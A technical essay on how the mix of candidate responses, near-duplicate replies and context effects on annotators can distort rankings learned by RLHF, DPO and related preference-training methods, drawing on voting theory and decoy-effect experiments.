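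The setting k controls how strongly training favours responses with high Borda scores. The mix of candidates affects the formula only through B(y), which makes IPO easier to analyse than DPO. Chen and colleagues used this formula to study a single round of training, where the mix is fixed, and repeated rounds, where the trained model supplies new candidates.

They first proved that no fixed sampling distribution over candidates can guarantee that a Condorcet winner, when there is one, gains the most probability from training. Suppose that, in a version of the grief prompt, 51% of annotators prefer the secular reply to the religious one, and 51% prefer it to a curt list of telephone numbers. The secular reply is then the Condorcet winner. But if 99% prefer the religious reply to the list, the religious reply has the higher Borda score whenever the list makes up more than about 2% of the candidates.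 Making the list rarer doesn't solve the problem in general, because the same failure would occur if the contest between the secular and religious replies were closer.

Chen and colleagues show that, for some transitive preferences, changing the mix of candidates can make the learned reward rank the best response in any position except last. For some other transitive preferences, no mix that includes every response reproduces the full order.

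They also proved that for any particular set of preferences with a Condorcet winner, some mix of candidates ranks the winner first. For example, nearly all the candidates can be copies of the winner. Every other response then has a Borda score close to its win rate against the winner, which is below 50%, while the winner's own score is close to 50%. If there is no Condorcet winner, there is still a smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside it, and some mix ranks that whole group above the rest.

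A designer needs to know people's preferences to choose the right mix, but the purpose of collecting comparisons is to learn those preferences. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating them from earlier comparisons, but leave the procedure to future work. They also point out that people and well-trained models tend to produce good responses more often than bad ones, which moves the mix in a helpful direction, though this is less reassuring when people disagree about what is good. If the mix concentrates on one response, annotators would also see few useful comparisons between the others, a drawback hidden by the assumption of unlimited data.

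Another way to keep a Condorcet winner ranked first is to replace the judgments on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this. A Condorcet winner then wins every comparison it appears in, so Bradley–Terry training ranks it first under any mix that allows every comparison. However, a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% majority, so the data no longer show how many people disagreed.

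Even when the ranking is stable, the mix of candidates can change how strongly IPO separates the responses. For example, suppose three responses have true Bradley–Terry scores of 2, 1 and −3. If the worst response makes up 80% of the candidates, the gap between the Borda scores of the top two is 0.055, because both beat it almost every time. If it makes up 20%, the gap is 0.187. With k set to 10, training multiplies the odds of the best response against the second by 1.7 in the first case and 6.5 in the second. A Bradley–Terry reward model would give a gap of 1 in both cases. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, for strongly transitive preferences that meet an additional condition on the win rates, shifting the mix towards higher-ranked responses makes the trained model more concentrated on the best ones.

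### How much welfare comparisons can lose

A ranking can be sensitive to the mix without much harm if the affected responses are about equally good. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the harm with a ratio called distortion. It divides the highest average utility that any permitted model could give people, if its developers knew everyone's utilities, by the average utility of the model that the training method produces. A distortion of 2 means that people get, on average, half the utility they could have had. The paper considers the worst case over all possible populations, again with unlimited data.

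Each person in the analysis gives every response a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in utilities multiplied by β. A higher β means more consistent choices. If someone picks a response worth 0 over a response worth 1 only 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

Some loss is unavoidable whatever the mix of candidates, because a comparison gives little information about how strongly a person feels. Suppose 10.5% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 89.5% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.05. With β at 4.6, the strong preferences of the few and the weak preferences of the many cancel out, and every comparison comes out at 50%. Nothing in the data distinguishes A from the rest, even though A has an average utility of 0.105 and each of the others has 0.045. Gölz and colleagues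 prove that, for this β, no method that gets one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below about 2.34.

The additional loss from RLHF and DPO depends on how the pairs are sampled and on how far the model is allowed to move from its starting point during training. Developers usually limit this movement so that the model keeps its other abilities.

| Sampling of the pairs | Limit on movement? | Worst-case distortion of RLHF and DPO |
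|---|---|---|
| Independent draws from any fixed mix | No | Between roughly β and a multiple of β² |
| Independent draws, very different from the starting model's responses | Yes | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Independent draws from the starting model | Yes | At least roughly β; no upper bound known |
| The second response depends on the first | Yes | No upper limit for some ways of pairing |

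The first row gives an upper bound of about 5.5 when β is 4.6. The bound holds for every mix of candidates, so a poor choice of candidates can do only limited damage if the model is free to move to the highest-scoring response.

The exponential case arises when the candidates include a very good response that the model being trained almost never writes. For a small example with the same structure, suppose 95% of people value response A at 0.22, B at 0 and C at 1, while the remaining 5% value only B, at 1. Response C makes up 98% of the candidates, and A and B make up 1% each. Against C, A wins 5.1% of comparisons and B wins 5.9%, because B's few supporters strongly prefer it to C. Almost all the comparisons involve C, so B gets a higher score than A. Yet A wins 70% of direct comparisons with B, and its average utility is about four times as high. If the starting model could easily produce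 C, this mistake wouldn't matter, because C has the highest score. But if the limit on how far training can move the model keeps C very rare, training will push the model towards B.

Developers can create a milder version of this mismatch when they train one model on comparisons between other models' responses, for example those in HelpSteer2 or HelpSteer3-Preference. Sampling candidates from the model being trained avoids the specific construction above, but it is an open question whether this also rules out large distortion.

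The last row of the table covers pairs whose two responses are not independent, as in HelpSteer2. The Borda theorem no longer applies, because responses no longer all face the same distribution of opponents. The choice of pairs can then decide the ranking, as in the earlier example where nobody compared the practical reply with the religious one. Gölz and colleagues prove that, for some ways of choosing pairs, the distortion of RLHF can be arbitrarily large at any value of β. They raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' comparisons, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often. They did not measure whether this changed the leaderboard. Nash learning, a training method that uses win rates instead of a single score, keeps distortion at the unavoidable minimum under all these sampling schemes.

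### The size of the effect in deployed models

These results show that the mix can change a ranking and that the damage can be large, but none of them measures the damage in a deployed model. A worst-case bound describes the least favourable population, and real populations may be much easier to serve. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion using people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and held out other ratings to calculate welfare. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.08 with a method that can serve different groups differently. These losses are fairly small, but choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among everything a chatbot could write, and the experiment did not test RLHF on a biased set of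 candidates.

Shirali and colleagues came closer to ordinary training by using the prompts and responses in HH-RLHF with invented preferences. One type of user preferred long text, another short, and the third medium. A standard reward model built on Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and a model trained with DPO agreed on 67.4%. Using labels on which all three types agreed, together with a modified training method, raised both figures by about four points. The candidates stayed the same throughout, so the gain came from accounting for disagreement between users, not from changing the mix.

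To estimate the effect of the mix for a real prompt, a researcher would need to know, for at least three kinds of response, how often people prefer each one to the others and how often the sampling process produces it. Most preference datasets don't contain this information. HH-RLHF and HelpSteer3-Preference have two responses per prompt, which gives at most one win rate and no evidence about how either response would do against a third. A reward model fills the gap by learning from similar prompts, which could either reduce the effect of an unusual mix or spread it to prompts where the mix was balanced.

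## Near-duplicate responses and the weight they gain

A kind of response can gain a larger share of the candidate responses by appearing in many wordings. For example, "I'm so sorry. Be patient with yourself, because grief takes time" and "I'm sorry for your loss. Healing is slow, so go easy on yourself" are different texts, but most people would judge them almost alike. Voting theorists call such near-duplicates clones.

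### Why samples contain so many

A language model often assigns most of its probability to a few answers to a prompt. Halpern and colleagues explain that each of these can appear in many forms, because the model can paraphrase it, reorder the explanation or change its length. Temperature sampling therefore rarely repeats a long text exactly but often repeats its substance. Suppose a model answers the grief prompt with a secular reply 80% of the time, a practical one 15% of the time and a religious one 5% of the time. Two independent draws will be the same kind 67% of the time, and in those cases an annotator's choice between them will reveal little about which kind people want.

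The number of versions of an answer in a dataset depends on the model and any filtering, as well as on what annotators like. Halpern and colleagues treat this as a consequence of how models generate text, but don't measure how often it happens.

### Independence of clones

In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Then someone argues that the two floors of the Chinese restaurant should count as separate options. Its supporters split evenly between the floors, with 26% for each, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48% of the first choices.

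Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987 that a voting rule should not allow this. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) gives the usual definition. Options are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. A rule is independent of clones if removing a clone never changes the result, except that a remaining clone replaces a removed winner. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, is one of the few well-known rules that qualify. In the restaurant example, it eliminates one floor, whose supporters then switch to the other, and the Chinese restaurant wins again.

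Conitzer and colleagues point out that Borda's rule badly violates the condition. Bradley–Terry training has the same problem because it ranks responses by their Borda scores. The two floors wouldn't cause an error by themselves here, because each still beats the Indian restaurant by 52% to 48% and no votes are split. Copies distort the Borda score by giving every other option more contests against the same opponent.

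Suppose 20 annotators rank three replies to the grief prompt:

| Number of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Secular | Religious | Practical |
| 5 | Religious | Secular | Practical |
| 5 | Practical | Secular | Religious |
| 3 | Religious | Practical | Secular |

The secular reply is the Condorcet winner, because it beats each of the others by 12 to 8. The religious reply beats the practical one by 15 to 5. Now add a second version of the practical reply, which everyone judges exactly like the first. If all the replies are equally common, the Borda scores are:

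| Reply | One version of each | Two versions of the practical reply |
|---|---|---|
| Secular | 56.7% | 57.5% |
| Religious | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Practical | 38.3% | 41.3% each |

Adding a copy of the practical reply, the least popular one, puts the religious reply ahead of the secular one, although nobody has changed their mind. This happens because the religious reply beats the practical one by a wider margin than the secular reply does, and the margins over the practical reply now count twice.

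The religious reply ranks first whenever practical replies, counting near-duplicates, make up more than 40% of the candidates. Clones are therefore one way the mix can become uneven, not a separate source of error. But they give a reason to call some mixes wrong, because a ranking of secular and religious comfort is hard to defend if it depends on how many ways a model can phrase a list of counsellors. Like other changes in the mix, adding copies can't reverse the order if preferences are strongly transitive.

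Real options are seldom perfect clones, because a few voters usually rank something between them. Delemazure studied near-clones under three voting rules that handle perfect clones correctly. With four or more candidates, each rule fails in some worst-case elections, however few voters separate the pair. But in data from Scottish local elections, figure-skating judges and small-group deliberations, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less often removing one of them changed the outcome.

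### A definition for reward learning

Tideman's condition concerns complete rankings and a single winner, whereas a reward model learns from pairs of responses and has to score every response. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) adapted the condition to reward models in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. They represent each response as a point in space, for example by using an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and similar texts tend to have embeddings that are close together. They also assume that annotators value nearby responses almost equally.

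Let r be the scores that a training method learns from a set of responses, and r′ the scores it learns after someone adds a new response x′. The method is robust to approximate clones if, for every set of responses and every tolerance δ above zero, there is a distance ε above zero such that whenever x′ lies within ε of an existing response x:

|r′(x) − r′(x′)| ≤ δ, and |r′(y) − r(y)| ≤ δ for every existing response y

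Under this definition, two near-duplicates get nearly the same score, and adding one of them barely changes any other score. It assumes that the win rates in the data match those of the population, because with less data an extra response could provide useful evidence.

Standard Bradley–Terry training fails this test even when the added response is an exact copy. Procaccia and colleagues use three types of annotator, making up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population, whose combined preferences over responses A, B and C form a cycle. With one copy of each response, A has a Borda score of 53% and B has 50%. Adding a second copy of C changes these scores to 51% for A and 53.5% for B. The fitted scores follow the same order as the Borda scores, so at least one of them must have moved by some fixed amount. Because the copy is at distance zero from the original, no choice of ε is small enough to prevent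 the change.

Developers can merge the data for exact copies before training. Near-duplicates are harder to handle because a rule for merging them needs a similarity cut-off, and a response just outside it would still count in full.

### Weighting responses by their uniqueness

Procaccia and colleagues propose to keep every response but give less weight to those in crowded areas. The method has four steps:

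1. Represent each candidate as a point, and choose a region of space to stand for all possible responses.
2. Give each candidate a weight equal to the share of the region that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. The weights add up to 1.
3. Multiply the penalty for each comparison by the weights of both responses.
4. Fit the scores as usual, with a small extra penalty on large scores so that a best fit always exists.

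Suppose the region is a square with sides of length 1, and there are candidates at three of its corners: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a near-duplicate of the last one at (0.9, 1), it gets a weight of 0.395 and the original's weight falls to 0.025. The weights of the other two candidates fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. Nearly all of the original's weight moves to the near-duplicate, but this matters little if people judge the two almost alike.

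The proof that this method is robust uses the same idea. A very close copy takes almost all its weight from the original, so the other weights barely change. If people judged the two exactly alike, splitting one weight between them would leave every score the same. Because people judge them only slightly differently, the scores change only slightly. In the example with 20 annotators, the two practical replies would share a weight of one third, and the secular reply would again rank first.

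The weighted method still ranks responses by a kind of Borda score, but it now compares each response with opponents spread evenly over the chosen region instead of opponents drawn from the model's own distribution. This helps when a response is common only because it has many wordings, but it may hurt when a response is common because it is good, since an isolated, eccentric reply can end up with more weight than any of several sensible ones.

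### A test with descriptions of Paris

Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on a single request, "Describe Paris". They had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and then play three types of visitor with different interests. For a second dataset, they added descriptions focused on restaurants, which are similar to those about food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons.

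The researchers trained small neural networks on embeddings of the descriptions and averaged the results over 20 runs. With standard training, romance had the highest average score in the original dataset, but art had the highest once they included the restaurant descriptions. With the weighted method, the average scores were about the same in both datasets. Romance also kept the highest average score when they used a different region of space to calculate the weights.

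The experiment shows that the reversal can occur with real text and a reward model that has to generalise, even when each response appears in only one comparison. It provides little evidence about how often this happens, because the visitors' tastes have the same cyclical pattern and proportions as those in the proof, and the researchers told the language model which topic to write about. Procaccia and colleagues note that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might not divide so sharply by topic, and say they make no claim about how common clones are in practice.

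### Deciding what counts as similar

The guarantee depends on the embedding, the measure of distance and the region that stands for all possible responses. Halpern and colleagues observe that designers must now specify when two responses count as close, rather than find every duplicate. That decision can be a judgment about values. An embedding might place "I'm keeping you in my prayers" next to "I'm keeping you in my thoughts" because both are short, warm and similarly worded. The weighted method would treat them almost as one reply, although some grieving people would care a great deal about the difference. An embedding might also place a short and a long version of the same advice far apart, so that each gets full weight.

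The choice of region matters too. The main Paris experiment used a cube in embedding space, and Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that much of it may not correspond to any reasonable answer. A second region that stayed closer to the observed responses gave similar results, which is reassuring for that prompt. A developer working with disputed questions would still need to check the distances against people's judgments. Voting theory defines clones by the votes themselves, which avoids this problem but requires many people to rank the same responses.

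### When annotators choose from more than two

Near-duplicates can also split the vote, as in the restaurant example, if annotators pick one response from a larger set. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) described this problem before the work on clone-robust training. Suppose half of all people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, and a model guesses a person's favourite pet. If the options are "dog" and "cat", each gets half the choices. Adding "feline" should leave "dog" with half and divide the other half between "cat" and "feline". A Bradley–Terry model extended to three options can't represent both results with one set of scores. Because it assumes IIA, equal scores for "dog" and "cat" mean that "dog" loses as many choices to "feline" as "cat" does.

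Training on such choices can reverse a majority preference. In another of their examples, 60% of people want one kind of message and 40% want another, and each set contains two messages of the majority's kind and one of the minority's. The majority splits evenly between its two messages, so each gets 30% of the choices, while the minority's message gets 40%. The best-fitting scores therefore put the minority's kind ahead by 0.29. With one message of each kind in every set, the majority's kind would have been ahead by 0.41.

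Xu and colleagues then worked out when this happens if a model samples the sets independently and people care only about the kind of response. Given enough data, both RLHF and DPO end up favouring the unpopular kind if the share of people who prefer the popular kind is smaller than that kind's average share of responses in sets containing both kinds. Suppose 80% of a model's responses are of the popular kind. In sets of four that contain both kinds, the average share is 66%, so training favours the unpopular kind even if 60% of people prefer the popular one. If 90% of the model's responses are of the popular kind, the same happens even if 70% of people prefer it. This kind of training can therefore push a model away from the answer most people want, and more so when the model already gives that answer often.

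The fault is much milder in ordinary pairwise data because a mixed pair always contains one response of each kind, so the average share is exactly 50% and any majority is large enough. Copies can still change the ranking of other responses through the Borda score, but they can't split the support for their own kind within a single comparison.

The researchers tested this with the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually gave a short answer, and GPT-4 added some background. GPT-4 also played the annotators, looking for a concise answer 30% of the time and for an informative one 70% of the time. The researchers made two training sets with 800 choices each:

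| Responses shown | GPT-4 answer chosen | Accuracy on 1,000 test pairs | Which answers the reward model usually scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from GPT-3.5, one from GPT-4 | About 70% | About 70% | GPT-4 |
| One from GPT-3.5, three from GPT-4 | About 70% | Below 50% | GPT-3.5 |

The simulated annotators were equally likely to choose a GPT-4 answer in both cases. But when the set contained three GPT-4 answers, each got only about 23% of the choices, while the single GPT-3.5 answer got 30%. The experiment used one prompt and a deliberately lopsided set, although Xu and colleagues report similar results with other prompts. It shows that the fault can affect a reward model built on a real language model, but it doesn't measure how large the fault is in data from human annotators.

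Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each choice into pairs might be more robust, but warn that this could have other flaws. In their example, the usual conversion doesn't help. It records three wins for the GPT-3.5 answer each time an annotator picks it, but only one loss each time an annotator picks a GPT-4 answer. With 100 annotators, GPT-3.5 wins 90 of these pairs and loses 70. Weighting by uniqueness wouldn't correct this, because if the GPT-4 answers are interchangeable, all 160 pairs get the same weight. Full rankings would correct it, because every annotator would then compare the GPT-3.5 answer with all three GPT-4 answers. Community Alignment uses the same conversion, but its jointly generated responses are less likely to split the vote in this way.

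With some training methods, near-duplicates can distort results even when people compare only two responses at a time. Inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) score a response by the probability of its exact text, whereas DPO compares that probability with the starting model's. Suppose 60% of people prefer an answer that has 10 equivalent wordings. Under Xu and colleagues' formula for inclusive learning, the model gives that answer 60% of the time if the less popular answer also has 10 wordings, but only 13% of the time if the less popular answer has 100. Longer answers usually have more possible wordings, so these methods could favour length even when most people want a short reply.

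Larger sets can also provide information that pairs lack. Halpern and colleagues describe a later result by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, who showed that, under certain assumptions, asking people for the best of three responses identifies their preferences almost completely, while pairwise choices do not. For example, if "dog", "cat" and "feline" each win half of their comparisons with the others, the results could mean that two of the words are near-duplicates or that all three are unrelated. When people choose among all three, "dog" gets 50% and "cat" and "feline" get 25% each, whereas three equally popular, unrelated options would get a third each. People's choices could therefore help to identify near-duplicates without an embedding, provided that the reward model doesn't assume IIA and enough people choose from the same or similar sets.

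## Experiments on how the options shown change people's judgments

The results on voting, reward learning and near-duplicates all assume that an annotator who prefers one reply to another keeps that preference regardless of which other replies are shown. Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested this assumption since the 1970s, mostly with products, gambles and shapes, and in only a few experiments with text. Adding a third option changes how people choose between the other two in some of these experiments but has no effect in others.

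### Three effects of a third option

The strict form of the assumption is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). A weaker condition, regularity, requires only that adding an option doesn't make people choose an existing option more often.

Suppose 100 annotators choose between a practical reply to the grief prompt and a warm one, and split evenly. The table shows how adding a third reply might change their choices. The numbers are invented, but each row follows the pattern of a known effect. The last column gives the gap between the practical and warm replies' Bradley–Terry scores, calculated after converting each choice into pairs in the usual way. Without a third reply, the gap is 0.

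| Third reply | Practical | Warm | Third | Effect | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reworded copy of the warm reply | 50 | 25 | 25 | Similarity | 0.69 |
| A practical reply with the same structure but worse advice | 58 | 38 | 4 | Attraction | 0.42 |
| A long manual with no warmth at all | 48 | 40 | 12 | Compromise | 0.18 |

All three rows break IIA, because the practical and warm replies no longer have equal shares. Only the attraction row breaks regularity. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava, 2025) recounts how researchers found evidence against IIA first and against regularity later. Amos Tversky demonstrated the similarity effect, which counted against IIA, in 1972. In 1977 the psychologist Duncan Luce remarked that no data had yet contradicted regularity. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto provided such data in 1982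 when they demonstrated the attraction effect.

In the similarity effect, near-duplicate options split votes between them. This doesn't require anyone to change their mind, so a group of people with fixed but different tastes can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

Such a group can't break regularity, because a new option can only take supporters away from the old ones. In the attraction row, the practical reply gains eight supporters, so at least eight people who would have chosen the warm reply now choose the practical one. The third reply, called a decoy, is clearly worse than the practical reply (the target) but not clearly worse than the warm reply (the competitor). *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the 1982 design, which many later experiments copied. Researchers describe each product by attributes such as price and quality,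 then ask one group to choose between two products and another group to choose from the same two plus a decoy.

In Itamar Simonson's compromise effect, from 1989, people tend to favour an option that lies between two others. Adding the manual makes the practical reply look like the moderate choice. If each annotator wanted a certain balance of advice and warmth, adding the manual would draw supporters only from the practical reply, which is nearest to it, and the warm reply would keep all 50. Instead, the practical reply gains ground on the warm one. If the practical reply's share had risen above 50, the compromise effect would have violated regularity too.

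In preference data, the attraction and compromise effects are harder to correct than vote splitting, which full rankings can undo. If the third reply changes what people prefer, the record "practical over warm" partly reflects the presence of that reply, and reweighting such records cannot recover what people would have chosen without it.

### When a decoy works

Attempts to reproduce the attraction effect have had mixed results. Researchers have reported it in choices between gambles and between consumer goods, in judgments of size, and in animals including honeybees and frogs. But Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) and Yang and Lynn (2014), among others, found inconsistent, weak or even reversed effects. Huber and his co-authors replied in the same year that the effect occurs only when people don't already strongly prefer one of the two main options, don't have strong feelings about the decoy,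 and can see that the decoy is worse than the target. They added that differences in how people weigh the attributes can hide the effect.

Trendl and colleagues (2021) met these conditions using films and found an effect of almost exactly zero. They concluded that the effect may be limited to artificial materials. If so, it would matter little for preference data, because a reply to a grieving person is more like a film than like an option described only by a price and a quality rating.

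Rath and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that many decoys are actually worse than both options. For example, a target rectangle might be 10 units wide and 5 high, a competitor 5 wide and 10 high, and a decoy 10 wide and 4 high. Someone who compares widths and heights can easily see that the decoy is smaller than the target, but not that it is smaller than the competitor, because the decoy is wider. Someone who judges by area sees that the target and competitor are both larger than the decoy, at 50 square units to its 40. If people choose the option that wins the most pairwise comparisons, the decoy gives the target an extra win for the first person, but it gives the target and competitor one each for the second person and so has no effect.

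To test this, Rath and colleagues designed star-like shapes and asked 67 students which of two would need less sand to fill out into a square. The students identified the better shape 18 percentage points more often when the decoy was beside the target than when it was beside the competitor. For rectangles, where the task was to find the larger area, the difference was 8.5 points. In a second experiment, the attraction effect appeared when 54 students chose among three stars arranged in a triangle. Rectangles in the same arrangement produced no effect on average, although earlier researchers had found a reversed effect.

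These results fit the explanation, but the stars were also less familiar than the rectangles and came with a different task, so dominance may not be the only cause. The questions also had correct answers, unlike a choice between religious and secular comfort. In preference data, a decoy reply should matter most when readers can quickly see that it is worse than one of the other two replies but can't easily compare it with the other.

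Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, reach a similar conclusion from an economic model. One of their examples has three phone plans:

| Plan | Monthly fee | Price per gigabyte | Cost of 11.35 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $11.00 | $3.45 | $50.16 |
| X′ | $32.00 | $1.60 | $50.16 |
| Y | $10.95 | $4.45 | $61.46 |

A person who uses 11.35 gigabytes a month should value X and X′ equally, and both well above Y. People can easily see that X is better than Y because the monthly fees are nearly identical, but comparing X′ with either of the others requires arithmetic. In the model, people have only a rough idea of what each option is worth and learn from the comparisons they find easy. Seeing that X is better than Y raises their opinion of X, but no easy comparison raises their opinion of X′.

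The model predicts that this bias isn't fixed and will shrink if X′ also becomes easy to compare with Y. That could explain why decoys work in some experiments and fail in others. Shubatt and Yang's experiments tested choices between two options and the prices people put on gambles and delayed payments, not decoys. In those experiments, people contradicted themselves on repeated questions 15 percentage points more often when the trade-off was hardest than when it was easiest.

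### Closed lists of answers

Survey researchers have found a simpler effect, which is that people can choose a listed answer they would not have volunteered. In an experiment reported in 1987, Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked people about the most important problem facing the country. Some people got an open question, and others got a list of problems that people rarely volunteer. Few people in the open group named any of the listed problems, but many of those given the list chose one.

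The list may not have changed anyone's preference between two problems. Someone who worries most about unemployment can still pick the most serious problem from a list that omits unemployment, but it would be a mistake to treat that choice as their main concern. The experiment therefore demonstrates poor coverage more than a context effect. It is the closest parallel to the case of an annotator who wants religious comfort and chooses the best of four secular replies.

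Open questions aren't a neutral standard either, because people answer with whatever comes to mind, and a list may remind them of something they care about but had forgotten. Annotators who wrote the reply they wanted, instead of choosing one, would have the same problem. Few people would think to ask for an explanation of how grief affects sleep, though many might value it once they saw it.

Closed lists also produce answers from people who have no opinion. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites survey research in which adding a "don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers. A forced choice between two replies has no such option. Suppose 60 annotators prefer the first reply, 20 prefer the second, and the other 20 have no preference and pick at random. The first reply then gets about 70 of the 100 choices. The fitted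 score gap is about 0.85, compared with 1.10 among the annotators who had a preference. The data look the same as they would if everyone had a slightly weaker preference.

### Experiments with people judging text

*Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Eickhoff, 2018) provides the clearest evidence that a decoy can affect judgments of text. Search engine developers pay crowdworkers to judge whether documents are relevant to a topic, a job much like preference annotation. Eickhoff took 150 sets of documents from collections of web pages, news reports and medical articles. Each set had one document that expert assessors had marked as relevant (A) and one that they hadn't (B). Workers saw these two with a third document and ranked all three. For one group, the third document was similar to B but matched the topic less well. For the other, it was irrelevant and unlike A or B.

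| Third document | Share of rankings with B first |
|---|---|
| Similar to B, but a worse match | 35% |
| Unrelated to A and B | 12% |

A was the most frequent first choice in both groups. These figures limit how often B could have been ranked first relative to A. In the group with the unrelated document, A got at least half of the remaining 88%, so B was ranked first at most 0.27 times as often as A. In the group with the similar document, A got at most 65%, so B was ranked first at least 0.54 times as often. Replacing the unrelated document with the similar one therefore at least roughly doubled the odds of B against A, a large violation of IIA.

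It is less clear that workers were irrational. Two similar documents might suggest that the topic is about whatever they have in common, so the third document may have given workers evidence about the topic. Eickhoff also used a formula based on shared words to identify the worse match, and a lower-scoring document need not look worse to a reader. Finally, a violation of regularity requires that people choose B more often from three documents than from A and B alone. Both groups saw three documents, so the experiment can't show whether this happened.

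Eickhoff also compared labels from the three-document task with labels from workers who judged each document alone. The three-document labels agreed with the experts 71% of the time, and the single-document labels 79%. Search systems trained on the three-document labels usually ranked documents less well. But the tasks differ in more than the decoy, since the three-document task allows only one winner and so forces workers to treat the other two documents as irrelevant even when they aren't.

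Records of real searches suggest a similar effect. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, analysed 2,685 queries from three earlier studies and found 792 documents that appeared near a similar but less relevant one. People were more likely to click on these documents than on comparable documents without such a neighbour, and rated them as more useful. The researchers used regression to adjust for other differences, but the neighbours were not randomly assigned. A document with several similar neighbours may cover the most popular reading of the query, which would attract clicks without any decoy effect.

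An experiment that did assign decoys at random found almost no overall effect. In *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation* (Liu and He, 2024), 540 people read search results about three possible effects of drugs on COVID-19 and rated each article's credibility on a five-point scale. For some participants, each page of results included an obviously false article next to a more plausible false one on the same subtopic. If the obvious falsehood worked as a decoy, it would make the plausible one seem more credible.

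| Topic | Plausible false article, no decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure drugs (ACE inhibitors and ARBs) | 3.95 | 3.98 |
| Hydroxychloroquine | 3.68 | 3.62 |
| Monoclonal antibodies | 3.96 | 4.01 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Liu and He then compared four subgroups for each topic, and the decoy significantly raised credibility in three of the 12 comparisons and significantly lowered it in one. One of the increases, from 3.95 to 4.44 on blood pressure drugs, was among people who opened the decoy before the plausible article. An effect should be strongest in this group, because many other participants may never have read the decoy. But participants chose which articles to open, and the comparison figures for this subgroup are identical to those for all participants without a decoy. The increase may therefore reflect existing differences between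 people who opened the decoy first and other participants, rather than an effect of the decoy.

The results for prior knowledge are also hard to reconcile. The decoy raised the false article's rating from 3.43 to 3.97 among people who thought they knew the answer about hydroxychloroquine, but lowered it from 3.97 to 3.40 among those who were unsure. In the search records, however, people who knew less about a topic gave higher usefulness ratings to documents with decoys. Because there were 12 comparisons and the effects went in both directions, the subgroup results are better treated as hypotheses for a new experiment than as findings.

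The task may explain why Eickhoff's result differs from Liu and He's. Eickhoff's workers had to rank three documents shown together. Liu and He's participants opened articles one at a time and rated each on its own scale, so they didn't have to compare them. If this is the reason, context effects are a greater risk when annotators choose the best of four replies than when they rate each reply separately. But two experiments with different materials can't establish this.

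The order of the options can matter as well as their content. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* reports an experiment in which people picking the best answer to a question strongly favoured those near the top of the list, and this preference grew with the number of answers. Shuffling the order stops this bias from favouring any particular kind of reply, but people's selections still contain less information about quality. Designers have to weigh the better coverage of larger candidate sets against less careful reading.

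### How far this reaches chatbot replies

The classic context effects can't occur when annotators see only two responses, as in most preference datasets. In Shubatt and Yang's model, hard comparisons between two options make choices noisier but don't favour either side. But if annotators find it hard to compare religious comfort with practical advice, their choices will split close to 50/50, and a reward model will score the two replies almost equally even if many annotators would clearly prefer one after more thought.

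People might also remember earlier replies and treat them as a third option. In HH-RLHF, the same person compares a new pair at every turn of a conversation, so a poor reply in one turn could make the replies in the next look better. Eickhoff found that early impressions can persist within a single judgment. Workers who guessed a document's relevance from uninformative details, such as its age, before reading it agreed with the experts 67% of the time, compared with 81% for workers who saw everything at once. This shows that people adjust too little after a first guess, but not that they carry comparisons over from one pair of replies to the next.

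Sets of three or four replies allow more context effects, and independent sampling may produce suitable decoys by accident. In the earlier example, the model gives a secular reply 80% of the time, a practical one 15% of the time and a religious one 5% of the time. Among sets of four that include a religious reply, 86% have exactly one religious reply and at least two secular ones. Only 8% have more than one religious reply. The secular replies will often differ in quality, and an annotator can easily see which is better because they are so alike. The worse one could then act as a decoy that makes the better one more attractive, while the single religious reply would have no decoy.

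This would favour the kind of reply the model already produces most often, whereas vote splitting would work against it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much the similar replies differ. Two equally good secular replies should mainly split the vote, but a good one should mainly gain votes when shown next to a visibly worse one. Knowing only the number of near-duplicates is therefore not enough to predict which kind of reply the data will favour.

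Existing datasets can't settle whether the options shown change people's judgments, for a mathematical reason. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) extends the Bradley–Terry approach so that each option can raise or lower the appeal of every other option in the set. It proves that choices from sets of a single size can't identify these influences, however much data there is. Suppose people choosing among three options pick the first 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Under the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the first option must beat the second in about 89% of direct comparisons. Without IIA, any rate in direct comparisons is consistent with the same data.

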